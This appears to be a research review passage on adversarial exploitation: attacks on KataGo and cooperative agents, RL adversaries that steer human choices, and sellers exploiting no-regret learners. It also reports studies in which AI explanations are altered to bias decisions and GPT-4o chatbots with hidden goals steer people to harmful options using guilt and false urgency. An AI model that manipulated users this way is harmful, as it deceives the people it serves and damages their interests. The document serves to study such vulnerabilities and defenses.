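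Rings seem to confuse KataGo because they are rare. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 summary of later experiments, KataGo's developer, David Wu, argues that self-play produces too few rings for the network to learn to judge them well. What it learns about ordinary fights between large groups doesn't carry over. Wang and colleagues tested the network on pairs of positions that differed only in the color of one stone, which broke the ring in one of them. The change didn't affect which groups were safe or what the best move was, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

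### Who else falls for it

The attacker did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Even these win rates are remarkable, since the best human players almost never beat either program. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted the replies KataGo would make, not those of its actual opponent.

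People can use the idea much more effectively. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to build the trap without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo run by someone else, which was the strongest program then available on an online Go server. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would expect to beat anyone. The attacker's exact moves suit one opponent, but other players have since used ring attacks against several more programs, so the underlying weakness is widespread.

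The attacker plays poorly against people. Tony Wang, a novice and one of the researchers, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the same server, where its rank settled around 17 kyu, a novice's grade. The attacker was at some disadvantage in these tests because its search predicted people's moves as if they played like KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, since the attacker also does badly against some earlier versions of KataGo.

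Weak play partly protected one early version. An expert who reviewed the games found that it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and that some of them happened to save the group the attacker was about to capture.

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best human players, and human novices beat the attacker, forming a loop like the one in rock-paper-scissors. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that such loops become rarer in real games as players improve. KataGo's losses show that a loop can survive at superhuman strength, but not how common such loops are. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

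### Three defenses

People had used KataGo heavily for three years without, as far as Wang and colleagues know, exploiting either weakness, which is one reason to train attackers as a form of audit. Once a weakness is known, fixing it might seem easy. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses by training new attackers against each. The new attackers found ring attacks that worked against all three:

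| Defended program | Its visits per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
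| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

By the same accounting, the original attacker's compute falls to 10% of its victim's, because Tseng and colleagues estimate that training KataGo took more compute than previously estimated.

KataGo's developer introduced the first defense in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked positions with a ring attack under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The defense worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using just 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues resumed the attacker's training against the new networks, and its win rate recovered to 47% when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

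Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December 2023 network that doesn't involve rings. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently expecting to capture one back. But the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which Go forbids, so a group of the attacker's stones that had looked dead survives. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits but won less often when KataGo searched more.

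In the same comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu suggests that the network overgeneralized because the shape is common and usually harmless, and the exact version of the repetition rule almost never matters. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions were the same under every version of the rule. KataGo's developer added examples of this attack and the newer ring attack to its training in February 2024. The May 2024 network still lost to an attacker that built larger, more elongated rings.

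For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. When it was KataGo's turn to train, it played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself. After nine rounds, KataGo with some search reliably beat every attacker except the last.

The researchers also trained a separate attacker that had not played any of the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the defended program's training compute. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defense did make attacks harder. But the original KataGo beat the defended version in 66% of games at 4,096 visits, which suggests that the defended version had become weaker at ordinary Go.

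The third defense replaced the convolutional network used by KataGo and similar programs with a vision transformer. Convolutional networks build up a representation of the board from small neighborhoods, so they might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and the rule might fail for a ring that stretches across the board. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one to roughly the level of top human players. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without further training, and an adapted version won 78% at 65,536 visits. The compute share in the table is so large partly because this program took little compute to train and partly because the figure includes the compute used for the original attacker. Adapting the attacker took less compute than training the program.

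Convolutional networks are therefore unlikely to be the only cause, though Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They suspect that self-play is a cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report a more hopeful result for a network that mixes the two designs. Using 24 recorded games by the original attacker, they estimated that the attack would succeed 70% of the time against a convolutional network and 24% of the time against the mixed one. But an attacker in a recorded game cannot adapt to a new opponent. Tseng and colleagues found that it was easy to defend against any fixed attack, but that their defenses failed when the attacker could keep learning.

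KataGo has changed a great deal since May 2024. The notes on its *Extra Networks* page indicate that training to fix blind spots continued through 2025. According to KataGo's training log, the project switched its self-play to transformer networks in August 2026, and its strongest rated network is now a transformer. Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against a newly trained attacker. Their ratings can't show whether the weakness remains, because they come only from games between KataGo networks. If all the networks misjudge rings and none plays specifically to form one, the weakness will not lower any network's rating.

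### A partner who walks the other way

Habits can be just as harmful between partners, but they are harder to find by training an attacker. In Go, anything that makes KataGo lose is good play. Partners in a cooperative game share a score, so an attacker can lower the victim's score just by not helping, which reveals nothing about the victim's habits.

In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) solve this by requiring the attacker to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one possible partner. Suppose two cooks meet in a narrow kitchen. They share 1 point if both keep left or both keep right, and nothing if they choose differently. The second cook, the attacker, can also walk out, which loses them a point. An unrestricted attacker always walks out. A rational attacker can't, because walking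 out is never the best response to any partner. It can still keep right against a cook who always keeps left, because keeping right is the best response to a cook who keeps right. The first cook can defend against this by choosing a side at random, which earns an average of 0.5 points whichever side the attacker picks.

The training method, called rational policy gradient, gives the attacker a practice partner known as a manipulator. The attacker tries only to score well with this partner.

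The manipulator learns to play in ways that teach the attacker habits that will fail against the victim. Garcia Segura and colleagues demonstrated this kind of shaping in the prisoner's dilemma. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and pair the attacker with the victim.

They tried this in Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare and deliver dishes in a small kitchen. An agent trained by self-play scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself and 4.6 when paired with the attacker. The agent had learned to expect that both players would circle the kitchen clockwise. The attacker walked counterclockwise, so the two met and each waited for the other to move. Walking counterclockwise is sensible with a partner who does the same.

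The method can also train more robust agents, with mixed results. In a coin-collecting game, a self-play agent's average reward fell from 0.98 in training to 0.16 under the more damaging of two attacks that met the rationality requirement. Under the same attack, an agent trained with one version of the method earned 0.84, and an agent trained with another version earned 0.25.

### What carries over to people

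These experiments show that an exploiter doesn't have to be more capable than its target, and that the target's general skill doesn't guarantee protection. The Go attacker plays like a novice and wins because it has learned what one opponent does in one kind of position. Both findings could plausibly apply to people, whose well-practiced habits also fail in unfamiliar situations, but none of these experiments targeted a person.

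The main difference between KataGo and a person is that KataGo's network stays the same from one game to the next. It can lose a ring a thousand times and build another in the next game. A person who lost half the board this way would probably want to know what had happened, and a short explanation would be enough to avoid repeating the mistake. Tseng and colleagues note that amateurs can defend against these attacks practically every time, and that variations in the ring hardly matter to them. KataGo still lost to rings of a slightly different shape after training on many examples. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that update a program while an attacker is still learning to beat it, which people already do to some extent.

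The Overcooked agent was less adaptable than a person would be. Two people blocking each other's way in a kitchen would soon step aside or say something. The fall from 240 to 4.6 is therefore weak evidence of how much a human cook would lose with the same partner.

But people adapt only to what they notice, and subtler losses are easier to miss than the sudden loss of a ring of stones. Most of Brockbank and Vul's players, for example, couldn't break their complex habits. If an exploiter gains only a little at a time from a habit that a person can't see, the person may adapt no more than a frozen program would.

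Getting enough practice would be a bigger obstacle. The ring attacker needed about a million games against an exact copy of its victim, and its search could compute that copy's reply at any point. Nobody can copy a person or play a million games against one. An attacker would have to learn from many people at once, or practice against a model built from their recorded choices.

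## Laboratory adversaries that learn to steer human choices

An adversary that needs a million practice games can play them against a model of human behavior instead of real people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built such models, trained adversaries against them and then tested the adversaries on new people. In each of three simple tasks, the adversary moved people's choices in the direction the researchers had picked.

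### A network that stands in for people

The first step is to record people doing a task with no adversary present and fit a neural network to their choices. Dezfouli and colleagues call this network the learner model. At each turn it receives the person's last action, the reward that followed and what is now on the screen, and it estimates how likely the person is to take each possible next action. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries a few numbers forward from turn to turn as a summary of what has happened so far. Ten numbers were enough for every task. *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 audit by George, Iyer and colleagues, uses only four to look for hidden steering in two of the tasks.

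In the second step, the researchers freeze the learner model and train a reinforcement learning program, the adversary, against it. The adversary controls what the simulated person sees or earns, and is rewarded when the simulated person does what the researchers want. In two of the three tasks it can also read the running summary, much as the Go attacker could query KataGo's network. The adversary for the simplest task trained for up to 900,000 steps.

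In the third step, a real person makes the choices instead of the learner model. The model takes the person's actions as input and updates its summary, which the adversary uses to select its next action.

The simulated person still learns during the task, but always in the same way, so the adversary exploits a fixed learning rule, as the shaper does in the prisoner's dilemma. Real people might learn differently once they became suspicious, and nobody in the recordings was facing an adversary.

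### Twenty-five rewards for each button

The first task comes from a competition to steer people's choices, announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019). A person chooses between two buttons 100 times and learns after each press whether it earned a one-cent reward. Before each press, the adversary decides whether each button will pay. It tries to get the person to press one of the buttons, the target, as often as possible.

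The adversary must assign a reward to each button on exactly 25 of the 100 trials, because steering the person would be trivial if it could reward the target button every time and the other button never. But a reward assigned to a button the person doesn't press still counts toward the 25, and the person never sees what that button would have given.

The timing of rewards can make one button seem much better than another. Suppose that over 100 trials someone is 90% likely to press the target on half of the trials and 50% likely on the rest. On average they press the target 70 times and the other button 30 times. If the adversary places all 50 rewards, 25 per button, on the trials where the target is 90% likely, the person collects an average of 22.5 rewards from the target and 2.5 from the other button. Pressing the target then seems to be rewarded about 32% of the time, and pressing the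 other button about 8%. If the person were 70% likely to press the target on every trial, both buttons would seem to give rewards 25% of the time and timing would make no difference, so the adversary has to predict when this person is likely to press each button.

Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their learner model to the choices of 484 people, using data published by Dan and Loewenstein. They then tested the adversary on 157 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. These people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the learner model. The effect may have been smaller in people because the new participants differed from the original 484.

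In simulated matches, the adversary first rewards the target button repeatedly until the person settles on it. It then uses up the other button's rewards while the person is unlikely to press that button. Meanwhile, it rewards the target less often, which barely changes the person's behavior and saves rewards for later. If the person presses the other button, the adversary briefly rewards the target more often.

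The adversary also exploited simulated people who tended to alternate between buttons. After trying the non-target button and getting nothing, they usually returned to the target on the next trial. The adversary assigned a reward to the non-target button on that trial, so they usually missed it.

### An attack fitted to one kind of learner

Dezfouli and colleagues also ran the whole procedure on Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates each button's worth from past rewards and tends to choose the better one. The adversary trained for Q-learning used different tactics. In the first half, it gave the target only a few rewards and the other button none, which was enough to keep the algorithm choosing the target 70% to 80% of the time. Toward the end, it used up the other button's rewards and rewarded the target more often to cancel their effect.

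They then swapped the two adversaries:

| Adversary trained on | Tested on | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Model of people | Model of people | 76.4% |
| Model of people | 157 people | 70% |
| Model of people | Model of Q-learning | 55.2% |
| Model of Q-learning | Q-learning | 73.4% |
| Model of Q-learning | Model of people | 58.1% |

Each adversary lost most of its effectiveness against the learner it hadn't trained on, as did the ring attacker against Go programs other than KataGo. The 58.1% comes from the learner model because nobody tested the Q-learning adversary on people. Still, this pattern would be expected if each attack depends on how a particular kind of learner behaves.

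Dan and Loewenstein had found the same thing in simulations where they fixed all the rewards in advance. A schedule optimized for Q-learning got a Q-learning program to choose the target 64% of the time. A schedule optimized for a different model of human choice reached only 53%, less than the 55% from the common-sense plan of putting all the target's rewards at the start and all the other button's at the end.

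Still, a rule built on a good guess about people can do as well as a trained adversary. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, entered the competition with a handwritten rule based on the theory that people like regularity. The rule rewards every second press of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, so there is always a new pattern to discover. Pressing the other button interrupts the pattern, which resumes only when the person commits to the target again. The rule rewards the other button mainly when the target is about to be rewarded too, or at the very end.

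This rule steered 262 people to the target 69.8% of the time, under the same reward limit and on the same website. Loewenstein reports in *Towards Choice Engineering* that designs based on quantitative models of choice were the most effective in the competition, but this seems to apply only to schedules fixed in advance, because the hand-written rule, which reacts to each press, beat every other entry of either type. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary did not take part, and the 0.2-percentage-point gap between its result and the rule's is not meaningful because they come from separate experiments. The adversary's advantage is that the same procedure can be applied to another task without anyone first having an insight about people.

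Any loss to the steered people was small. Someone who presses the target all 100 times earns exactly 25 rewards, and someone who presses at random earns 25 on average. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues found that people facing their rule also earned about 25. But those who divided their presses fairly evenly earned 28, compared with 24.6 for everyone else. The difference was worth a few cents, which the others might have earned by exploring more. Since people were trying to collect as many rewards as possible, even this small loss counts against their goal.

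### Rearranging the rare signals

The second task tests whether people can stop themselves from acting. In each of 350 trials, a shape appears on the screen. In 315 trials it is a "go" shape, such as an orange circle, and the person should press the space bar. In the other 35 it is a "no-go" shape, such as a blue triangle, and the person should do nothing. The adversary orders the shapes to cause as many mistakes as possible, but it can't change how many of each there are.

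This adversary's only inputs were the number of trials that had passed and the number of shapes of each kind it had used, so it could not adapt to the person's responses. Dezfouli and colleagues trained it on a learner model based on data from 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order, then tested it on 139 others. The average number of mistakes rose from 9.5 with random order to 11.7 with the adversary.

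People in the random-order data made more no-go mistakes as the task went on, and the adversary moved more of the no-go shapes toward the end. It did not put them all there. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that if it had, people would have needed to stay alert for only a short period.

About two extra mistakes in 350 trials is a small effect, though the adversary had very limited means of causing them. The analysis left out anyone in either condition who made 32 mistakes or more. This may have removed some of the people the adversary affected most, so the true effect could be somewhat larger. The two groups took part at different times, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomized one.

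### Building trust and using it up

The third task is a ten-round game between a person, called the investor, and the adversary, called the trustee. In each round the investor receives 20 units and decides how many to send to the trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum and keeps the rest.

When an investor sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30. If the trustee returns 25% of that, the investor loses 2.5 units, and if it returns 50%, the investor gains 5. The trustee earns most in any single round by returning nothing, but 232 people who received random repayments generally sent more after getting a larger share back. A greedy trustee therefore has to return some money now so that the investor sends more later.

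Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries on a learner model of those 232 people. The first was rewarded for whatever it kept in each round. It repaid generously at first, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When someone sent very little in an early round, it sometimes returned as much as 75% to encourage them. With 209 new people, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

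The second adversary was scored only at the end of the game, losing points for any difference between the two players' total earnings. With 155 new people, it left a smaller gap than either the greedy adversary or random repayment did. It was also generous early on, this time because it had to encourage larger investments before it could divide the money evenly. If an investor sends fewer than 5 units, they still hold more than 15, while the trustee has less than 15 even after the tripling, so no repayment can make the round equal. If the investor sends 10 units, the trustee can return 10 of the resulting 30, leaving both players with 20.

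Both adversaries relied on people's habit of trusting a partner who has just repaid them. The same method can hurt or help the investor, depending on the score the researchers choose.

### Small stakes and short tasks

Participants received 40 cents for taking part and could earn at most another 50 cents in the two-button task. The buttons differed only in their payments, so the adversary never had to overcome an existing preference. Getting someone to pick one of two buttons they don't care about 70% of the time instead of 50% is probably much easier than getting them to change banks. Low stakes also give people little reason to look for a trick.

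The tasks were also short, with 100 presses or ten rounds. Nobody could take a night to think or ask a friend for advice, and the adversary controlled all the feedback a person received. A longer task could favor either side. People might figure out what the adversary was doing, as most players did with the simplest rock-paper-scissors bots, but the adversary would also have more data on each person.

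The participants were people who do paid tasks online, and they may click faster and care less than others would. A learner model fitted to them might predict other people badly. Even within this population, the adversaries for the two-button and trust tasks did somewhat worse against people than against the learner model.

Dezfouli and colleagues identify a more general weakness. An adversary can push people into situations that rarely occurred in the recorded data, where the learner model has little to base its predictions on. They kept their networks small to limit this problem. They also suggest testing an adversary on people, retraining the learner model on the results and repeating until the desired behavior appears. They expect this would often work, but they didn't try it.

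### Altering an AI's explanations

Li and Yin later used a similar model of people in a task closer to real work. In their study, *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people make a decision after seeing an AI system's recommendation and an explanation of it. The explanation lists scores for how strongly each piece of information counts for or against the recommendation. If the system predicts that someone earns more than $50,000 a year, for example, a university degree might count in favor and short working hours against.

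The four tasks were predicting a person's income, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, judging whether a text was politically biased, and judging whether a text was toxic. Li and Yin first recorded 272 people making 15 such decisions each, and fitted a small neural network for each task. The networks correctly predicted between 65% and 79% of people's decisions, compared with 50% for random guessing.

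To steer a decision, the program starts with random scores and adjusts them in small steps. Each step increases the network's predicted probability that a person will make the desired decision. The scores must add up to support the AI's recommendation so that the explanation doesn't openly contradict it. The program never queries the AI system, so the explanation contains no information about how the system reached its recommendation.

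Because each decision stands alone, the program does not need to plan far ahead, as a reinforcement learning adversary does. It only has to find the explanation that works best on a fixed model of people.

Li and Yin first used this method to make people's decisions less fair. They pushed people to predict high incomes for men and low ones for women, and to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. They also pushed people to find bias in Democratic-leaning texts but not Republican-leaning ones, and to call attacks on white people toxic but not attacks on Black people.

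Li and Yin showed the altered explanations to 310 people and compared their decisions with those of 603 people who saw explanations from two standard methods. Everyone doing the same task saw the same AI predictions. Li and Yin measured unfairness by how much the rates of false positives and false negatives differed between the two groups being judged. The altered explanations clearly increased unfairness in three of the eight combinations of task and measure: the difference in false positives in the income and reoffending tasks, and the difference in false negatives in the political bias task. The effect on false positives in the toxicity task was weaker and could more easily be due to chance.

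The network predicted only 65% of decisions in the political bias task, yet that task produced one of the clear effects. A model that is often wrong about individuals can apparently still shift a group. Participants also had some reason to resist, since they earned a $1 bonus on top of $1.20 if they answered more than 85% correctly.

The same method helped people when it was given a different target. Li and Yin estimated the best answer to each question by combining human and AI judgments, then changed the explanations to steer people toward it. Accuracy improved in three of the four tasks. The exception was the toxicity task, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

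People who saw altered explanations, harmful or helpful, rated them about as useful, clear and trustworthy as other people rated the standard ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. But each person saw only one type of explanation, and the survey had no question about whether someone had tampered with the scores. People who had been warned, or who could compare two explanations side by side, might notice the changes more often.

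### Chatbots with a hidden goal

A system can influence someone in many more ways through conversation than by choosing rewards or scores. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to talk with one of three chatbots. One was meant to help. Another had a hidden goal of steering the person toward a particular bad option. The third had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature, such as guilt and false urgency.

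All three were the same model, GPT-4o, with different instructions. The manipulative versions were told they would earn 100 points if the person picked the hidden target, 50 for another harmful option and 0 for the best one. These points were only text in the instructions. The model was not trained on them and did not learn from one participant how to handle the next. It also received each participant's answers to a short personality test, and instructions to exploit vulnerabilities associated with their traits.

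The adversaries above learned people's habits by practicing on a model of human behavior, while GPT-4o in this experiment had to rely on what it had already learned about people. The results therefore show how well a chatbot can steer people when it is only instructed to, but not how much better, if at all, it would do after training on which of its messages worked.

Each participant dealt with three situations, either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or personal problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might be a product that probably didn't exist, one that was over budget, or one with a low price but a costly subscription. Participants rated the options before and after talking with the chatbot for at least ten turns.

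In the purchase scenarios, people shifted toward a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative chatbot. With the helpful chatbot, they did so in 28.3% of cases according to Sabour and colleagues' results, or 35.8% according to their abstract. For personal problems, the rates were about 42% with the manipulative chatbots and 12.8% with the helpful one.

A switch from one harmful option to another counts as a harmful shift, so not all of these people started with the good option. The helpful chatbot also moved people toward the good option in 31.7% of purchase cases, compared with about 5% for the manipulative chatbots. The study had no group that received no advice, so it's hard to say how much of the gap comes from manipulation and how much from good advice.

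Participants also answered on behalf of a made-up customer or a made-up person with a problem, and their pay of about £8 didn't depend on choosing well. Someone spending their own money might check whether a fitness tracker exists. But Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental illnesses to protect them from distress, and some of these people might have been easier to manipulate.

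Most participants found even the manipulative chatbots helpful. The list of tactics made no measurable difference to how many people shifted toward harmful options, but it may have made the chatbot's manipulation easier to notice. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of those who used the chatbot with the list mentioned, unprompted, that it seemed to have a motive of its own, compared with 13.2% of those who used the chatbot with the same goal but no list.

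## Sellers that exploit buyers who learn predictably

Someone who never changes a habit is easy to exploit, but someone who adapts can also be exploited if they adapt predictably. The shaper in the prisoner's dilemma exploited an opponent that kept learning, and the greedy trustee built up investors' trust before using it. Computer scientists have studied the same problem mathematically in repeated games and auctions, where an optimizer plans its moves against a learner whose learning rule it knows.

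### Learning from running totals

Regret is a standard measure of how well a learner did. It is the total payoff the learner would have earned by playing its best single action in every round, against the same moves by the opponent, minus what it actually earned. If an advertiser earned $90, and the best constant bid would have earned $100, the advertiser's regret is $10. In symbols, let *u*ₜ(*b*) be what action *b* pays in round *t*, and let *b*ₜ be the action the learner chose:

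Regret = maxᵦ Σₜ *u*ₜ(*b*) − Σₜ *u*ₜ(*b*ₜ)

A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round approaches zero as the match gets longer, whatever the opponent does.

Many no-regret programs keep a running total of the points each action has earned, or would have earned, and favor the action with the highest total. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) call such learners mean-based in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*. Multiplicative weights, a widely used example, chooses each action with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of η times its running total, where η is the learning rate. With η at 0.1, the program picks an action that is 30 points ahead of the only alternative about 95% of the time. Anyone who knows the totals can usually predict the program's next move, even though it adapts constantly.

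The natural benchmark for the optimizer is the Stackelberg value, the most it can earn per round by committing to one policy and letting the other side best-respond. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, an optimizer can earn almost this much against any no-regret learner by playing the same policy every round, because the learner eventually settles on its best response. The paper also gives a game in which the optimizer earns much more by changing its policy partway through.

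### A match in two halves

In this game, the optimizer chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left, Middle or Right. The first number in each cell is the optimizer's payoff, and the second is the learner's:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Deng and colleagues use a small payoff that shrinks as the match gets longer, where this table has 0.01.

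The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which gives it 2. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimizer loses 2 per round. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it gets at most 0 on average, whatever the learner does. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Now suppose the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500, against a learner that always picks the action with the highest running total:

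| After round | Left's total | Middle's total | Right's total | Optimizer's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 | 0 |
| 505 | 0 | −495 | 0 | 0 |
| 750 | −245 | −250 | 0 | 490 |
| 1,000 | −495 | 0 | 0 | 990 |

In the first half, the learner plays Left, and Middle's total falls far behind. When the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left loses its small lead within five rounds and the learner moves to Right. Middle has been the better choice since round 501, but its total doesn't catch up until the match is over. The optimizer earns an average of 0.99 per round, which approaches 1 in longer matches.

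The learner has no regret because it earned 0 in total, and no single action played for the whole match would have earned more. Since regret is measured only against such fixed actions, it doesn't reflect the mistake of playing Right for the entire second half.

### Free first, expensive later

Braverman and colleagues had already found a similar weakness in auctions. In their model, a seller offers a single buyer one item per round, such as an advertising slot beside search results. In one example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter and 1 in the remaining quarter. The buyer knows the value in each round, but the seller knows only these frequencies. With the best constant price, the seller earns an average of 0.25 per round, or 150 over 600 rounds.

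The seller can do better by offering the buyer a choice between not bidding and bidding 1. For the first 300 rounds, a bid of 1 gets the item for free. For the last 300, it costs 1. A mean-based buyer keeps a separate running total for each possible value:

- When the item is worth 1/4, the buyer gains 1/4 from each free item and loses 3/4 from each one it pays for. The gains from the free half cover the losses until round 400, when the buyer stops bidding in these rounds.
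- When the item is worth 1/2, each paid item costs the buyer exactly what a free one gained, so it keeps buying to the end.
- When the item is worth 1, the buyer never loses by bidding and always buys.

The seller earns 100 between rounds 301 and 400, when the buyer always buys. It earns another 100 over the last 200 rounds, when the buyer buys half the time. The total of 200 is a third more than the best constant price would earn.

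The buyer is not necessarily worse off than under a constant price. It gains 75 overall, which is half of what it would have gained at a constant price of 1/4 but the same as at 1/2. Both prices earn the seller the same amount, so neither is the obvious comparison. But the buyer had gained 150 by the end of the free half, and it lost half of that by continuing to buy when the item cost more than it was worth.

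With more options, the seller can take nearly all of the item's value to the buyer. Under each option, the seller at first offers nothing, then gives the item away for a while, then charges 1 until the end. The seller staggers the options so that each becomes free just as the previous one starts to charge.

Suppose the free stages last 100 rounds and the item is always worth 0.25 to the buyer. When the first option starts to charge, its running total is 25 and the second option's is 0. The first total then falls by 0.75 per round while the second rises by 0.25, so they meet after 25 rounds. Until then, the buyer pays 1 per round for an item it could get for free by switching. It then switches and gets 75 free items before the second option starts to charge, and the cycle repeats. In every 100 rounds, the buyer pays 25 for items worth 25. If the item were worth 0.60, the buyer would take 60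 rounds to switch and pay 60, so the seller can collect the item's full value without knowing what it is.

In the exact construction, the free stages gradually get shorter. Braverman and colleagues prove that the seller's revenue from a mean-based buyer can come arbitrarily close to the buyer's full value. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends the result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

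Braverman and colleagues admit that such an auction looks nothing like a real one. It also works only if the buyer is willing to bid more than the item is worth, which makes no sense in ordinary auction formats. They therefore studied buyers who never bid above that value. Against such buyers, the seller's best plan is an auction in which buyers pay what they bid and the minimum bid falls over time.

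In the same 600-round example, the seller can lower the minimum bid from 1/2 to 1/4 after round 200. When the item is worth 1, the buyer keeps bidding 1/2 to the end, even though 1/4 would now win, because bidding 1/2 would have earned more over all the rounds so far. The seller earns 175, more than the 150 from a constant price but less than the 200 from the free-then-expensive plan.

### Learners that resist

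In the two-halves match, the learner would have earned 495 more points if it had played Middle every time it played Right. Swap regret measures this kind of missed gain. It is the most the learner could have gained by choosing one replacement for each action and playing that replacement in every round where it played the original action. A no-swap-regret learner is one whose swap regret per round approaches zero.

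Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer playing against a no-swap-regret learner can earn more than the Stackelberg value per round only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the match gets longer. The bound follows from grouping the rounds by the learner's action. If the learner has almost no swap regret, its action in each group is nearly a best response to the optimizer's average strategy in that group. The optimizer could therefore have earned about as much in those rounds by committing to that average strategy, and no such commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value.

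Low swap regret is also necessary for this protection. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that if a learner's swap regret can reach *R*, there is a game in which an optimizer earns *R*/2 more than the Stackelberg value over the match. Programs with low swap regret exist, but they may learn more slowly. By the bounds the paper cites, a learner with 100 actions needs roughly 100 times as many rounds to reduce its swap regret per round to a given level as it needs for ordinary regret.

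Mansour and colleagues show that a buyer whose private value changes can still be exploited even if it runs a separate no-swap-regret program for each value. Braverman and colleagues designed a buyer that also compares its results with what it would have earned by acting as if the item were worth less. In the free-then-expensive auction, a buyer with a value of 1/2 would have done better to copy what it did at a value of 1/4 and stop at round 400. A seller facing a buyer that learns from this comparison can earn essentially no more than it would by charging the best constant price.

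Deng and colleagues prove that in some games, an optimizer cannot beat the Stackelberg value in the long run against any no-regret learner. This holds when one side's gain is the other's loss, as in poker, or when the learner has only two actions. The language model that the shaper exploited in the prisoner's dilemma also had only two actions, but the result doesn't apply to it because it did not have low regret. It ended up earning 0.10 per round, when constant defection would have earned at least 1.

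In a match of limited length, the optimizer can still make a small profit in these win-or-lose games. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) gives bounds on this profit when the learner uses multiplicative weights. With three actions, a learning rate of 0.01 and payoffs between −1 and 1, the profit is at most about 160 points over 10,000 rounds.

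Budgets make protection harder, because a learner that spends money now may miss better opportunities later, while one that saves may never get a better opportunity, so no learner with a budget can guarantee low regret against every opponent. In *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026) nevertheless constructed a learner that limits any optimizer to a budget-adjusted version of the Stackelberg value. The learner has to randomize, because an optimizer that can simulate a deterministic learner will win every round of matching pennies.

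### How hard it is to find the best plan

An optimizer that knows the learner's rule exactly may still struggle to find the best plan, because each move changes how the learner will respond later. Deng and colleagues describe this as a steering problem. The learner's running totals are like a position on a map, and the learner plays a different action in each region. The optimizer's moves change that position, and the optimizer may have to steer through unprofitable regions to reach profitable ones.

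No efficient program can, in general, find the best plan against a learner unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis first proved this for a learner that always plays the action with the best record, but their proof only ruled out efficiently finding plans extremely close to the best one. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proves that against a learner using multiplicative weights, it is hard even to find a plan that falls short of the best by at most a certain fixed amount per round.

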